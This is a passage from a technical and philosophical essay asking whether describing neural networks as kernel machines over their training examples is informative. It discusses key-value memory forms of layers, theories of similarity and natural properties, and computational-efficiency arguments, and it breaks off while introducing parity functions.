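Engineers rarely use plain gradient descent on the whole dataset. They usually estimate the gradient from small random batches, and often use optimisers that also use earlier gradients or rescale each parameter separately. Domingos allows for batches by multiplying each example's term by 1 when it is in the current batch and by 0 otherwise. Bell and colleagues' sum is exact for batches and for other methods whose steps add up gradients from the training data.

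Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend Domingos's formula to four common optimisers, including Adam, for which Courtois and colleagues had not found a version. The paper keeps the integrated formula without dividing by the path kernel, so the error signal stays inside the integral. With momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward, the formula compares the query's gradient at one time with an example's gradient at an earlier time, and the weight on the comparison decays exponentially with the delay. Adaptive optimisers such as RMSprop add a rescaling that shrinks directions in which past gradients were large.

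These formulas give the expected output, averaged over all the random batches that training might have drawn, with an error proportional to the learning rate. Bell and colleagues' sum, by contrast, applies to one particular network. Guo and colleagues also assume that the network is smooth, but networks with ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, are smooth only in pieces.

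Guo and colleagues say their results support a "feature-space memory" view, in which training stores information in the parameters and the network retrieves it by learned similarity. The storage claim is uncontroversial, since the parameters are all that remains of training, but the retrieval claim does not follow from the formula. With Adam, the similarity between a query and an example depends on gradients from two different times and a running record of past gradients. The formula describes how the parameters came to produce an output, whereas retrieval would have to happen when the query arrives.

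### A linear layer as a memory of its training

The memory form that Irie and colleagues give for a linear layer needs no approximation. When a layer with the weight matrix W receives the training input xₜ, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is the outer product of two vectors, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output and the input xₜ. One step of gradient descent therefore adds eₜ ⊗ xₜ to the matrix, where ⊗ is the outer product and eₜ is minus the learning rate times the gradient at the output. After T inputs,

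W = W₀ + e₁ ⊗ x₁ + … + e_T ⊗ x_T,

and for a query x the layer gives

Wx = W₀x + (x₁·x)e₁ + … + (x_T·x)e_T.

The trained layer's output is the untrained layer's output plus the output of a key-value memory, whose keys are the past inputs and whose values are the error vectors. The memory has a separate item for each time an input appears in a batch, so storing it would take far more space than storing the layer's matrix.

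For example, take a layer with two inputs and one output, weights that start at (0, 0), a learning rate of 0.5 and half the squared error as the loss. The first training input is (1, 0) with target 2. The output is 0, so the error value is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the weights become (1, 0). The second input is (1, 1) with target 3. The output is 1, so the error value is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the weights become (2, 1). For the query (0.5, 0.2), the memory gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.2. Multiplying the query by the final weights gives the same result, 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2.

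If another such layer is trained on the single input (2, 1) with target 2, the error value is 1 and the weights are again (2, 1). The two layers are identical, but their memories have different keys and a different number of items, so the memory is determined by the training and not by the finished layer alone.

This affects the paper's remark that in the memory form "nothing is forgotten". The record keeps every item, including any that later items cancel out, but the layer keeps only their sum. Irie and colleagues call this compression lossy in their introduction, and they define equivalence as giving the same output for every input, so their mathematics does not commit them to anything beyond matching outputs. They say the proofs are trivial and the result goes back to the 1960s. Their contribution was to compute the memory for actual networks and look at which training inputs received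 high scores.

The identity does imply that training can change W only in the directions of the training inputs. If a query is at right angles to all of them, each score is 0 and the layer outputs W₀x, as it did before training. For example, training on multiples of (1, 0) cannot change the layer's response to (0, 1). This restriction disappears once the training inputs span the input space, which usually happens early in training. After that, any matrix can be written with those inputs as keys.

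In a deep network, the inputs to a later layer come from earlier layers that are also learning. An earlier version of those layers produced the keys stored early in training, while the final version produces the query, so a photograph might match its own key poorly. Writing this as a kernel on photographs would require attaching the time of storage to each input, much like Bell and colleagues' flag.

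The identity also depends on the optimiser. Adam rescales every entry of the matrix separately, so the update may no longer be an outer product of the input and a single vector. One can still split it into keys and values, but the keys are no longer simply the inputs.

Gershman and colleagues review this result under the heading of the ubiquity of key-value memory. They say that linear layers effectively memorise the error patterns from training, and note that people also remember errors especially well. They show that one general scheme yields several classical models of memory, and the attention step in transformers, depending on how it measures similarity and how sharply it separates good matches from poor ones.

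If so many systems fit the scheme, we learn little about any one of them from the fact that it fits. The linear layer fits because of its learning rule, whatever task it learns. Gershman and colleagues' proposal about the brain has more content because it places the keys in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and the values in the neocortex. Experiments could refute this placement, but not the bare claim that some set of keys and values exists.

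### Feed-forward layers as memories

Transformers also contain feed-forward layers, which process each position in a text separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write such a layer, leaving out constants, as

FF(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + … + f(x·kₘ)vₘ,

where f is a function such as ReLU. The rows of the layer's first matrix are the keys kᵢ, and those of the second are the values vᵢ. Unlike the keys in Irie and colleagues' identity, these keys are parameters and not past inputs.

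Every layer of this design has this form, including one with random parameters, so the form is a matter of notation. We have less choice of keys than in a linear layer, where we can choose almost any. Because ReLU acts on each score separately, the layer's output bends where a score crosses 0, and this largely fixes the keys. Doubling a key and halving its value leaves the output unchanged, but replacing the keys with a rotated set usually changes it.

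Geva and colleagues credit the observation about the form to earlier work and ask what the keys respond to. They sampled 160 keys from a language model with 16 layers of 4,096 keys each. For each key, they found the 25 passages in the training text that produced the highest scores and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 65% to 80% of the passages fitted a pattern. Keys in the lower layers tended to respond to wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television programmes.

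They also converted each value into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that followed the key's highest-scoring passage. The two almost never matched in the lower layers, but they matched up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses. This is strong evidence that some keys and values are connected, although for most pairs in the upper layers the value's top prediction was a different word.

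These findings are about a particular trained network and could have turned out otherwise. They are also evidence against treating the layer as a lookup table. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single value, so most outputs were combinations not found in any one memory.

Geva and colleagues did not report the same exercise on an untrained network, so it is hard to know how much of the pattern-finding depends on training. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) provides such a comparison, using different tests. It mainly compares the keys and values with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activity into interpretable features. The two did about equally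 well, which suggests that researchers can often study the layer's own parts directly.

They also included transformers with random parameters. One test used a simple classifier to detect properties such as the sentiment of a text from a few of the layer's activations. The average score was 0.827 for the trained layer and 0.798 for the random one in Gemma-2-2B, and 0.876 and 0.837 in Llama-3.1-8B. These differences are small compared with the variation in the scores, so success on this test is weak evidence of what training has stored. Random keys can respond to real properties of a text because the text has structure.

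Intervening on the parameters is a better test. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which researchers changed either the keys or the values of language models and found that changing the keys generally worked better. This is a little awkward for the simple picture in which keys are an index and values hold the content, since correcting a fact would then normally mean changing the values. But it is a result about the two sets of parameters that no one could have predicted from the notation alone.

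*MemoryLLM* (2026) instead changes the design of the network. In an ordinary transformer, the input to a feed-forward layer mixes information from the whole preceding text, so it is unclear what a key responds to. *MemoryLLM* trains these layers on the vectors for individual tokens (words or pieces of words) without any context. Since a model has a finite list of tokens, one can calculate in advance how strongly each key responds to each token. This design gives a definite meaning to the description of the layer as a memory.

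### Learners in general

The bookkeeping behind these theorems fits any learner that changes step by step. Let fₜ be what the learner would output after t examples. Then

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + (f₁(x) − f₀(x)) + … + (f_T(x) − f_{T−1}(x)),

because everything in between cancels. If we credit each change to the example that came before it, the final output is a sum over training examples. This is true of a network, of a person revising an opinion, and of a program that changes its answers at random whenever it receives an example. With a flag to separate stored examples from queries, each of these sums is also a kernel machine.

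Gradient descent adds a rule for the size of each change, and that rule excludes some learners. Suppose a program keeps a table of outputs for the whole numbers. When it sees an example, it writes the label beside that number and the next one. Training it on 3 changes its answer for 4, but training it on 4 does not change its answer for 3. Plain gradient descent with very small steps cannot behave like this because the tangent kernel is symmetric. If an error at 3 would change the output at 4, an equal error at 4 would change the output at 3 by the same amount, starting from the same parameters. The kernel of an input with itself is also never negative, so a very small step on one example cannot move its output away from the label.

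Both properties describe how a network's outputs respond to further training, and they hold for the prime detector as well as for a language model. They do not limit which function the network has learned by the end of training. To test them on a finished network, a researcher would need its parameters, so that she could train it a little further on one input and measure how its output changed on another.

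## Whether a natural kernel answers the objection

The triviality objection relies on kernels built from the function itself. Domingos's defenders can reply that nobody would use such a kernel to compare two photographs. On this view, calling a network a kernel machine is informative if the kernel is a natural measure of similarity, one that people might use even if they had never heard of the network. But "natural" is hard to define, because almost anything counts as a measure of similarity.

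### Why similarity is cheap

Nelson Goodman made this complaint in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (Goodman, 2020, in French translation). If two things are similar whenever they share a property, everything is similar to everything else, since any two things share some property. If they have to share all their properties, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties doesn't help if every set of things defines a property that its members share.

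Four things, a, b, c and d, form 16 sets, including the empty one. If each set counts as a property, a and b share 4 properties, because both belong to {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, b, c, d}. Every other pair also shares 4, because a set that contains both members can include or omit each of the remaining two things, which gives 2 × 2 possibilities. Among n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

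Satosi Watanabe proved a version of this for predicates. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that the duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. The proof, which Blumson sets out in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, starts from the most specific descriptions available, such as the six numbers a die can show. Every other predicate about the result combines some of these with "or". For example, "lands on an even number" means "lands two, four or six". This gives 2⁶ = 64 predicates. For any two different results, 16 predicates apply to both, 16 only to the first and 16 only to the second, so the two always share a third of the predicates that apply to either.

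The number of properties that two inputs share is a kernel. If we give each input one feature for every set of inputs, equal to 1 if the input is in the set and 0 if it isn't, the dot product counts the sets that two inputs share. With four possible inputs, the count is 8 if the two are identical and 4 if they differ. Apart from a scale and a constant, this is the lookup-table kernel. A machine with this kernel gives the same output for every input it hasn't stored, because such an input is equally similar to all the stored examples.

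A learner therefore has to give some properties more weight than others, and any nonnegative weights produce a kernel. Putting all the weight on the set of primes gives the primality kernel. The lookup table and the prime detector use the same list of properties with different weights, and the word "similarity" applies to both.

Goodman thinks the weights depend on who is comparing, and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the suitcases' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owners care about where they are going. Naming the relevant respect removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary, since "97 and 7 are similar in being prime" just means that both are prime. The word is equally unnecessary in describing the machine that classifies 97 by its similarity to 7.

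Goodman also applies the point to prediction. Suppose we have plotted several measurements on a graph. Wherever the next one falls, some curve will pass through it and all the others, so it will resemble them in some way. We can therefore be sure that the future will resemble the past, but we can't say how. Likewise, someone who says only that a network answers by similarity to its training examples hasn't said what kind of similarity determines its answers.

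Discarding silly properties does not solve the problem. Blumson shows that if we keep only the predicates that something actually satisfies, any two different things still share a third of them. If we keep only the most specific predicates, two different things share none, and the corresponding kernel is the lookup table again. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. Quine (1969) had already noted that defining similarity by shared properties leaves us with the unpromising task of deciding what to count as a property.

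### Lewis's natural properties

David Lewis tried to give that task an objective basis. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983), he accepts that every class of things, however miscellaneous, is a property, but holds that only a small minority of properties are natural. Natural properties make the things that share them resemble one another, and they account for what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Having a certain electric charge might be perfectly natural, being metallic less so, and belonging to an arbitrary list of objects hardly natural at all.

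One of Lewis's reasons for wanting natural properties closely matches the problem with kernels. He thinks the laws of nature are the regularities in the theory of the world that best balances simplicity and informativeness. But one can make any theory look simple by inventing a word for it. Let F be a predicate that applies to everything in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in other worlds. The theory then reduces to "everything is F". The kernel f(x)f(x′) similarly reduces any function f to one stored example and one weight. Lewis therefore requires a theory's basic vocabulary to refer only to perfectly natural properties.

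He uses the same idea against a different argument of Putnam's, about reference. Putnam claimed that any consistent theory comes out true of any sufficiently large world if we interpret its words suitably, so it is unclear what makes one interpretation correct. A rule about which interpretations are allowed is just more theory, and its words need interpreting too. Lewis answers that the world restricts the interpretations, because some things are more natural than others and so more eligible to be what a word refers to. With few eligible interpretations, a theory can be false under all of them, so "we accomplish something if we manage to achieve" a fit.

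The best argument for requiring a natural kernel is that if only a few kernels are eligible, a function may not be a kernel machine over the stored examples with any of them, so we learn something when it is. Kernels are also an easier case than Lewis's in one respect, because a speaker can write down the kernel's formula and leave no room for reinterpretation.

But his own list of natural properties is of little use for comparing photographs. Blumson points out that the properties at the top of the list, such as the charges and spins of particles, are not the respects in which ordinary objects usually resemble each other. A defender of Domingos needs a more modest kind of naturalness that applies to pixels and words.

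### A limit on what can be grouped together

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind face a similar choice. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between inputs, outputs and other states. Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 paper on triviality arguments examines the charge that such a description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour (Godfrey-Smith, *Online Papers*).

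In *The Swapping Constraint*, Schiller retells his main example, which starts with a vending machine that sells Coke for 15 cents and accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins. The machine needs three states, for 0, 5 and 10 cents received. Suppose we drop the coins into a bucket of water instead. Each coin makes ripples that depend on the coins before it, and no pattern of ripples ever recurs exactly. If we attach a device that sorts the patterns into "nothing", "a Coke" and "a Coke and 5 cents change", the bucket behaves like the vending machine. The water is part of a vending machine because of how somebody designed the sorting.

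Godfrey-Smith concludes that avoiding trivial cases requires some constraint on which physical states may be grouped as one formal state. He also recognises that such a constraint would be a drawback for functionalists, who value loose conditions that let systems made of very different materials share an organisation.

Requiring the grouped states to be similar enough leaves open, as Schiller points out, in what way they must be similar. He proposes instead that two physical states count as the same formal state only if swapping them would leave the organisation of the system unchanged. In the bucket, a swap would alter the later ripples, and someone would have to adjust the sorting device.

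Swapping does not rule out contrived kernels, since one can replace the stored 7 in the primality machine with 13 without changing any output. But Schiller's strategy of replacing a vague word with checkable conditions is useful here too.

### Four tests for a kernel

People who call a kernel natural may mean any of four things:

- Someone chose it, or could have chosen it, before knowing the function.
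- It would be the same if the training labels were different.
- One can state it briefly without mentioning the function.
- It is useful for learning or describing other functions.

A kernel can pass some of these tests and fail others. Someone who builds the kernel f(x)f(x′) from the function f(x) = x gets the dot product xx′, one of the most widely used kernels. It is short, doesn't depend on labels and is useful elsewhere, but in this case its designer chose it to fit f. The formula alone therefore doesn't show whether someone chose the kernel in advance.

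No kernel is useful for every function. Kernel-target alignment, the score that Cristianini and colleagues use to compare a kernel with a set of labels, shows why. Suppose there are two inputs, each labeled +1 or −1, and a kernel that is 1 for identical inputs and k for different ones. If k = 0, which is the lookup table, the score is 0.71 whether the labels agree or differ. If k = 0.61, as in the earlier Gaussian example, the score is 0.97 if they agree and 0.24 if they differ. If k = 1, it is 1 if they agree and 0 if they differ. Choosing a kernel amounts to assuming which inputs have the same label, and a better score on some labels means a worse score on others.

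The table applies the tests to five kernels, taking the function in question to be the one that the kernel helps to describe.

| Kernel | Chosen before the function is known | Independent of the labels | Brief without mentioning the function | Useful for other functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Yes | Yes, unless someone tunes its width | Yes | Yes |
| Tangent kernel at initialisation | Yes | Yes | Yes for very wide networks, otherwise it needs the starting parameters | Yes |
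| Path kernel | No, only the recipe for computing it | No | Only as instructions for training the network | Perhaps, on related tasks |
| Primality kernel | No | No | No, since it restates the function | Hardly |
| "Ideal" kernel built from labels | No | No | No | Hardly |

### The Gaussian kernel

The Gaussian kernel passes all four tests, but it can still be a poor measure of similarity. Corfield (2007), in *Kernels in Machine Learning I*, considers handwritten digits stored as 30 by 30 grids of grey values. If a "1" moves a couple of pixels to the right, it looks the same to us, but its list of 900 grey values changes a lot.

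Suppose the "1" is a vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, with ink equal to 1 and paper equal to 0. The shifted copy differs from the original in 40 pixels, while a blank page differs from it in 20. With a Gaussian kernel of any width, the original is therefore more similar to the blank page than to the shifted "1".

According to Corfield, this may not matter with enough training data, since some stored "1" will be in nearly the right place. One can also add shifted copies of the important examples, which some people find ad hoc, or build a kernel that ignores small shifts. He then asks why we don't learn the kernel. Learning it would mean giving up at least one of the tests.

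So even when it is informative to say that a function is a Gaussian kernel machine over a given training set, the machine may not compare inputs in a way we would recognise.

### The tangent kernel at initialisation

Before training, a network has a tangent kernel that depends on its architecture and random starting parameters but not on any labels. For very wide networks, the randomness averages out and researchers can calculate the kernel from a formula. This initial kernel is the most natural one for describing a network.

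It is also the kernel for which Domingos's conclusion comes closest to being true. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* explains that in the limit of infinite width, under the usual scaling of the parameters, the tangent kernel does not change during training. Suppose the last hidden layer has N neurons, each connected to the output by a weight of about 1/√N. The training signal reaches each neuron through that weight, so the neuron's response changes by only about 1/√N. The output adds up N such changes, each multiplied by its neuron's weight, so it changes by about N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. As N grows, training can still change the output while each neuron's response barely moves, so a neuron that detects cars after training must have detected them before.

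For such a network, "it is a kernel machine" is a substantive claim. Nobody fitted the kernel to the answer, and the claim implies that individual neurons don't learn new features. But whether an ordinary network is close to this limit is an empirical question. A commenter on the post cites a study that compared trained networks with kernel machines using the networks' own tangent kernels. The kernel machines were less accurate by about 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR, a set of small photographs, and 18% on part of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Widening the networks reduced the gap but did not close it.

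The earlier one-parameter model, f(x) = wx + w²x²/2, shows the difference. At w = 0, where training starts, its tangent kernel is xx′, so every kernel machine with this kernel and no added constant is a straight line through the origin. The trained model gave 1.305 at the input 1 and 3.42 at the input 2, but a line through the origin that gives 1.305 at 1 gives 2.61 at 2. The claim that the trained model is a kernel machine with its starting kernel is therefore false.

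In the discussion, one critic of the post's interpretation argues that features might be combinations of many neurons, which could change even if no single neuron does, and asks for experiments on the insides of these models. The post's defenders reply that most such combinations shouldn't change either, and that a fixed tangent kernel limits what a network can carry over from one task to another. They also mention a study that used a tangent kernel to transfer learning between tasks. The researchers first trained the network in the ordinary way, because they found this useful for learning good representations, so the kernel they transferred depended on the labels.

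### The path kernel

The path kernel is less natural than the tangent kernel at the start of training, because the path kernel adds up the tangent kernels along the path the parameters take, and that path depends partly on the labels.

The path kernel can depend strongly on the training label. We trained the same one-parameter model on the input 1 with two different labels, stopping each time when the error had fallen to 13% of its initial size. The path kernel between the inputs −2 and 1 is 0.47 (slightly similar) with the label 1.5, and −9.25 (very dissimilar) with the label −0.4. The tangent kernel at initialisation is −2 in both cases.

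The path kernel arguably has a short description that doesn't mention the finished function: "train this network on these data and add up the dot products of its gradients". But anyone who follows these instructions has trained the network and could use it to compute the answer directly. This is still better than defining the kernel as f(x)f(x′), because the recipe is available beforehand and is the same for every task. However, the formula doesn't show that the training examples resemble the query in any way we would have thought of before.

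### Kernels made from the answers

The primality kernel fails the tests if the function we want to describe is primality. But suppose a researcher trains a network on whole numbers, doesn't know what it has learned, and finds that its outputs match those of the machine that stores 7 and uses the primality kernel. She has discovered that the network detects primes, and this is a real discovery because she could state the kernel without consulting the network. The stored 7 is irrelevant, so it doesn't support the idea that the network remembers examples.

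The "ideal" kernel of Cristianini and colleagues consists of the labels, so it would have a perfect alignment score whatever they were. In practice, a learner has only the table of products yᵢyⱼ for the training inputs, which doesn't cover new inputs. Adjusting a kernel towards this table is useful only if the improvement carries over to labels not used in the adjustment. In their breast cancer experiment, the improvement carried over only with the larger share of labels.

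### Learning a metric

Recursive feature machines answer Corfield's question by learning the kernel within strict limits. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) introduced them to a wide readership in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*. The kernel depends on the distance

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)),

where M is a matrix that says how much each direction in the input counts. At the start M treats all directions alike. The algorithm fits an ordinary kernel machine to the labelled examples and calculates the gradient of the fitted function at each training input, which lists how fast the output changes with each coordinate. It then replaces M by the average outer product of these gradients with themselves, fits a new machine, and repeats.

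Suppose the true function is 3x₁, so the second coordinate is irrelevant. Suppose also that the first fit has the gradient (2.8, 0.4) everywhere. The new M has rows (7.84, 1.12) and (1.12, 0.16). Two inputs that differ by 1 in the first coordinate are then 2.8 apart, while two that differ by 1 in the second are only 0.4 apart. The next machine's output will therefore depend only weakly on the second coordinate.

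This kernel depends on the labels, and M can be large, with 405,450 separate entries for images of 900 pixels. Yet the algorithm can't produce every kernel. If the inputs are whole numbers, each given as a single coordinate, M is one number that changes only the kernel's width, so training can't turn it into the primality kernel. Dependence on the labels is harmless if the labels can change the kernel in only a few ways. The tests are best treated as rough signs of how much of the answer has gone into the kernel.

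Recursive feature machines also weaken the inference from "kernel machine" to "no representation learning". They store examples and compare queries with them, but their learned matrix M still amounts to a new way of representing the input. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained them on modular arithmetic, the task on which a network memorised first and found a general rule later. The machines fitted the training sums exactly from the start but got almost all the others wrong. After more updates to M, they got all the others right. M had developed a regular repeating pattern, which the researchers also found in neural networks that had solved the task.

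The method also works beyond toy problems. In *xRFM* (2025), Beaglehole, Holzmüller and colleagues add a tree that divides large datasets into parts, each with its own learned metric. In their own comparison with 31 other methods, it performed best overall across 100 datasets that required predicting a number, and was competitive with the best methods across 200 classification datasets. These machines were built as kernel machines, so the results don't show that a neural network is one, although Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that networks learn features through the same average of gradients.

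### Is naturalness in the eye of the beholder?

If naturalness comes in degrees, the reply is stronger for some kernels than for others. A Gaussian kernel with a width tuned on the labels is slightly less independent than one with a fixed width, a recursive feature machine's kernel is less independent again, and f(x)f(x′) is the least independent. There may be no point on this scale where a description becomes trivial. Lewis faced the same difficulty with reference and accepted it, allowing an unnatural interpretation to be correct if it fits well enough.

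A more worrying possibility is that naturalness depends on language. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, and "bleen" for the reverse. "Grue" looks contrived to us because its definition mentions a date, but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green". Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats grue emeralds and the ugly duckling as examples of one kind of relativity, which he traces to logic and language.

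The brevity test is the most vulnerable to this objection. In a programming language with a built-in command for testing primes, the primality kernel takes one short line. Lewis would answer that green is objectively more natural than grue, but it is hard to see how one kernel for comparing spreadsheets could be objectively more natural than another. The reply to the triviality objection needs only a vocabulary that the speaker and listener agreed on before anyone looked at the function, and that vocabulary need not be objectively natural. Curtis-Trudel similarly asks only for non-arbitrary reasons to prefer a labelling scheme, not for a uniquely correct one.

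Two equally natural kernels can still give different similarities. Goodman asks whether middle C is more similar to the C an octave higher or to the D next to it. A Gaussian kernel on the distance d in semitones, exp(−d²/8), gives 0.61 for the D and almost 0 for the higher C. Placing the notes on a circle, where notes an octave apart share a point, gives the kernel exp(−2 sin²(πd/12)), which is also 0.61 for the D but 1 for the higher C. Both kernels pass all four tests. If the same function of pitch could be written with either kernel, the credit each stored note received could depend on which kernel we chose, and naturalness would give us no reason to prefer either answer.

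### A natural kernel and the process

Even with an uncontroversial kernel, describing a function as a kernel machine doesn't settle how it is computed. A shop till that charges £3 per item computes f(x) = 3x, which is a kernel machine with the dot product as its kernel, one stored example (1 item, £3) and a weight of 3. The description is not trivial, because most pricing schemes, including any with a discount for large orders, don't fit it. A customer who remembers the price of one item and scales it up might work out the total in roughly this way. But the till may just multiply by 3 without storing any example, and it's possible that nobody has ever bought exactly one item.

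The same is true of very wide networks. If a network stays close to its starting tangent kernel, we can calculate what it would have learned from other labels without training it again. But the network still answers a query by passing the input through its layers. A natural kernel therefore makes the description non-trivial, but it doesn't support Domingos's claim that the network works by comparing the query with what it has memorised.

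## Whether efficiency answers the objection

The primality kernel is contrived, and it also saves no work, since evaluating it for a query requires testing whether the query is prime. A defender of the kernel description might therefore judge kernels by how much work they save instead of how natural they are. On this view, calling a function a kernel machine is informative if comparing the query with stored examples takes less work than computing the function from scratch.

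### A waterfall that plays chess

This reply adapts an argument against Searle from Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Water that enters a waterfall in different physical states leaves it in different states. Suppose we assign a starting state to each of many chess positions and label the resulting final state with a good move in that position. Under these labels, the waterfall turns positions into good moves. With other labels, it would factor numbers.

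Aaronson asks how someone would use the waterfall during a game. They would have to work out which starting state stands for the position on the board, let the water fall, and then work out which move the final state stands for. The labels help only if someone has already found the good moves. Aaronson conjectures that for any program that plays chess by consulting the waterfall, there is another that plays equally well, with similar time and memory, and never consults it. He has no proof, and says that being certain would require detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls.

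Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, had already faced a similar difficulty. They wanted to identify the hardest problems among those that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They could not simply call a problem hardest if a polynomial-time program could use its answers to solve every other problem in the group. Such a program can solve the other problems without those answers, so every problem in the group would count as hardest. The usual solution is to allow the program only a tiny working memory, proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

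Aaronson concludes from this, as a general rule, that anyone who claims two computations are equivalent should translate between them with a kind of program too weak to do either one. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) repeats the rule and says that the supposed equivalence of chess and waterfalls has little substance without such a translation.

### How much of the work the kernel does

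In a kernel machine, the kernel K acts as the translation, because it turns a query and a stored example into a number that the machine can add up. The machine that stores only the number 7 and uses the primality kernel does just one multiplication by 1 apart from evaluating K. A program that can evaluate K doesn't need the 7, since K(x, x) is 1 when x is prime and 0 when it isn't. Such a program is like Aaronson's chess program that ignores the waterfall.

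His rule also shows how to make the claim nontrivial. Suppose we allow only kernels that a device with a fixed amount of memory can compute in one pass over the digits of the two numbers. For any finite list of stored examples, a larger device of the same kind can then compute the weighted sum of their similarities to the query. But mathematicians proved in the 1960s that no device of this kind recognises the primes. So no kernel machine with such a kernel and finitely many examples recognises them either, and the claim that primality is a kernel machine becomes false instead of trivially true.

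The Gaussian kernel passes this kind of test. To compare two 900-pixel images, it subtracts one from the other pixel by pixel, squares the 900 differences, adds them up and applies one exponential. The calculation is the same whether the machine sorts handwritten digits or X-rays, so whatever distinguishes the two tasks must be in the examples and their weights.

The path kernel does badly on efficiency, because anyone who can compute it already has the trained network, and evaluating it takes far more work than running that network. It requires the network's gradient at the query for every stage of training, and the standard way to calculate a gradient starts by running the network. Bell and colleagues needed about 200 points per training step for a close match. At that rate, a network trained for 1,000 steps would take about 200,000 runs per query, compared with one run of the network itself.

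The lookup table fails in the opposite way. Its kernel does almost no computation, but the table has to store every input whose output isn't 0. Someone who insists on efficiency has to limit both how much computation the kernel does and how many examples are stored.

### Ten trillion stored pairs

The memory form of a linear layer avoids the first problem because its kernel is only a dot product, but it needs more storage. Irie and colleagues calculate that it must store every entry of every key and value, or (input size + output size) × T numbers for T training inputs, in addition to the layer's starting weights.

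The table compares the two forms of an example layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, in a language model trained in one pass over 10¹³ tokens. The comparison uses two bytes per number and leaves out the starting weights.

| | Weight matrix | Stored pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to store | 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁷ | 8,192 × 10¹³ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Space | About 34 megabytes | About 160 petabytes |
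| Multiplications per query | About 1.7 × 10⁷ | About 8 × 10¹⁶ |

In one layer of one network, the memory is about five billion times as large as the matrix. It would be smaller than the matrix only if the layer had started from zero and trained on fewer than 2,048 tokens.

Irie and colleagues say that the memory form is "not a practical form for regular settings". They add that engineers have used the same identity in the other direction, replacing a growing list of keys and values with one matrix of fixed size to make attention more efficient. They think a system that stores everything isn't necessarily better than one with a fixed size, because it must also retrieve the right items. The two forms here give identical outputs, so storing the extra 8 × 10¹⁶ numbers doesn't improve the answers.

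Domingos answers the complaint about storage by saying that the examples are superposed in the weights, so they are "effectively all stored and matched simultaneously", and the space and time needed for an answer don't depend on their number. He counts this as an advantage over ordinary kernel machines, which have long been hard to scale up because they usually have to compare every pair of examples during learning. For 10¹³ examples, that would mean about 5 × 10²⁵ comparisons.

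### Whether superposed examples are stored

Each training input has affected the weights, but that does not mean the weights still contain it. The key-value memory described at the start, which stores 10 under the key (1, 0) and 20 under the key (1, 1), reduces to the single vector (30, 20). Querying that vector with the first key returns 30 instead of 10, and querying it with the second returns 50 instead of 20.

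A layer returns stored values exactly if the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, but a layer with 4,096 inputs has room for only 4,096 such keys. With more keys, each answer also includes contributions from other items. If the 10¹³ keys and values were random, with all the keys of length 1 and all the values equally long, the squared dot product of two different keys would average 1/4,096. A query with one stored key would then return that key's value plus interference about √(10¹³/4,096) ≈ 50,000 times as large.

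Real training data are not random, and a passage that recurs thousands of times can leave a strong trace. Shalizi acknowledges in his notes on language models that they sometimes reproduce particular sequences exactly. But he says that they "simply lack the capacity" to memorise everything they trained on, and he puts their size at roughly 10⁹ to 10¹¹ parameters. Even a network with 10¹¹ parameters of 16 bits each has only 0.16 bits per token if it was trained on 10¹³ tokens. Writing down one token from a list of 65,536 takes 16 bits, so storing all the training text would require compressing it a hundredfold, which is more than ordinary text allows.

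So Domingos's network is efficient because it doesn't keep the examples. Saying that it "stores" them might mean only that each example once changed the weights, which takes no extra space. If it means that the examples are still available for comparison, the network would need the 160 petabytes. Domingos needs the second meaning to say that a network memorises its data and uses them directly, but the first to explain why the network is small.

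He could answer that matching doesn't require retrieval, since multiplying the query by a linear layer's weights gives the same total as matching it with every stored key. But many other sets of keys and values give the same total, so the time saved doesn't show that the layer matches the query with its training inputs in particular.

### The price of a kernel fixed in advance

Another measure of efficiency is the number of examples a kernel machine needs. If the kernel is one that anyone could have chosen before seeing the labels, some functions need a very large number of examples. Parity functions are the clearest case. Suppose the inputs have n bits, each written as +1 or −1. A parity function multiplies the bits in some set of positions, so its output is +1 if an even number of them are −1 and −1 otherwise. There are 2ⁿ such sets, counting the empty set, whose parity is always 1.

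The parities are orthonormal. The product of two different parities averages to 0 over all inputs, because it is another parity, which is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. The product of a parity with itself averages to 1. The 2ⁿ parities are therefore like perpendicular axes of length 1, and every function on n bits is a weighted sum of them.

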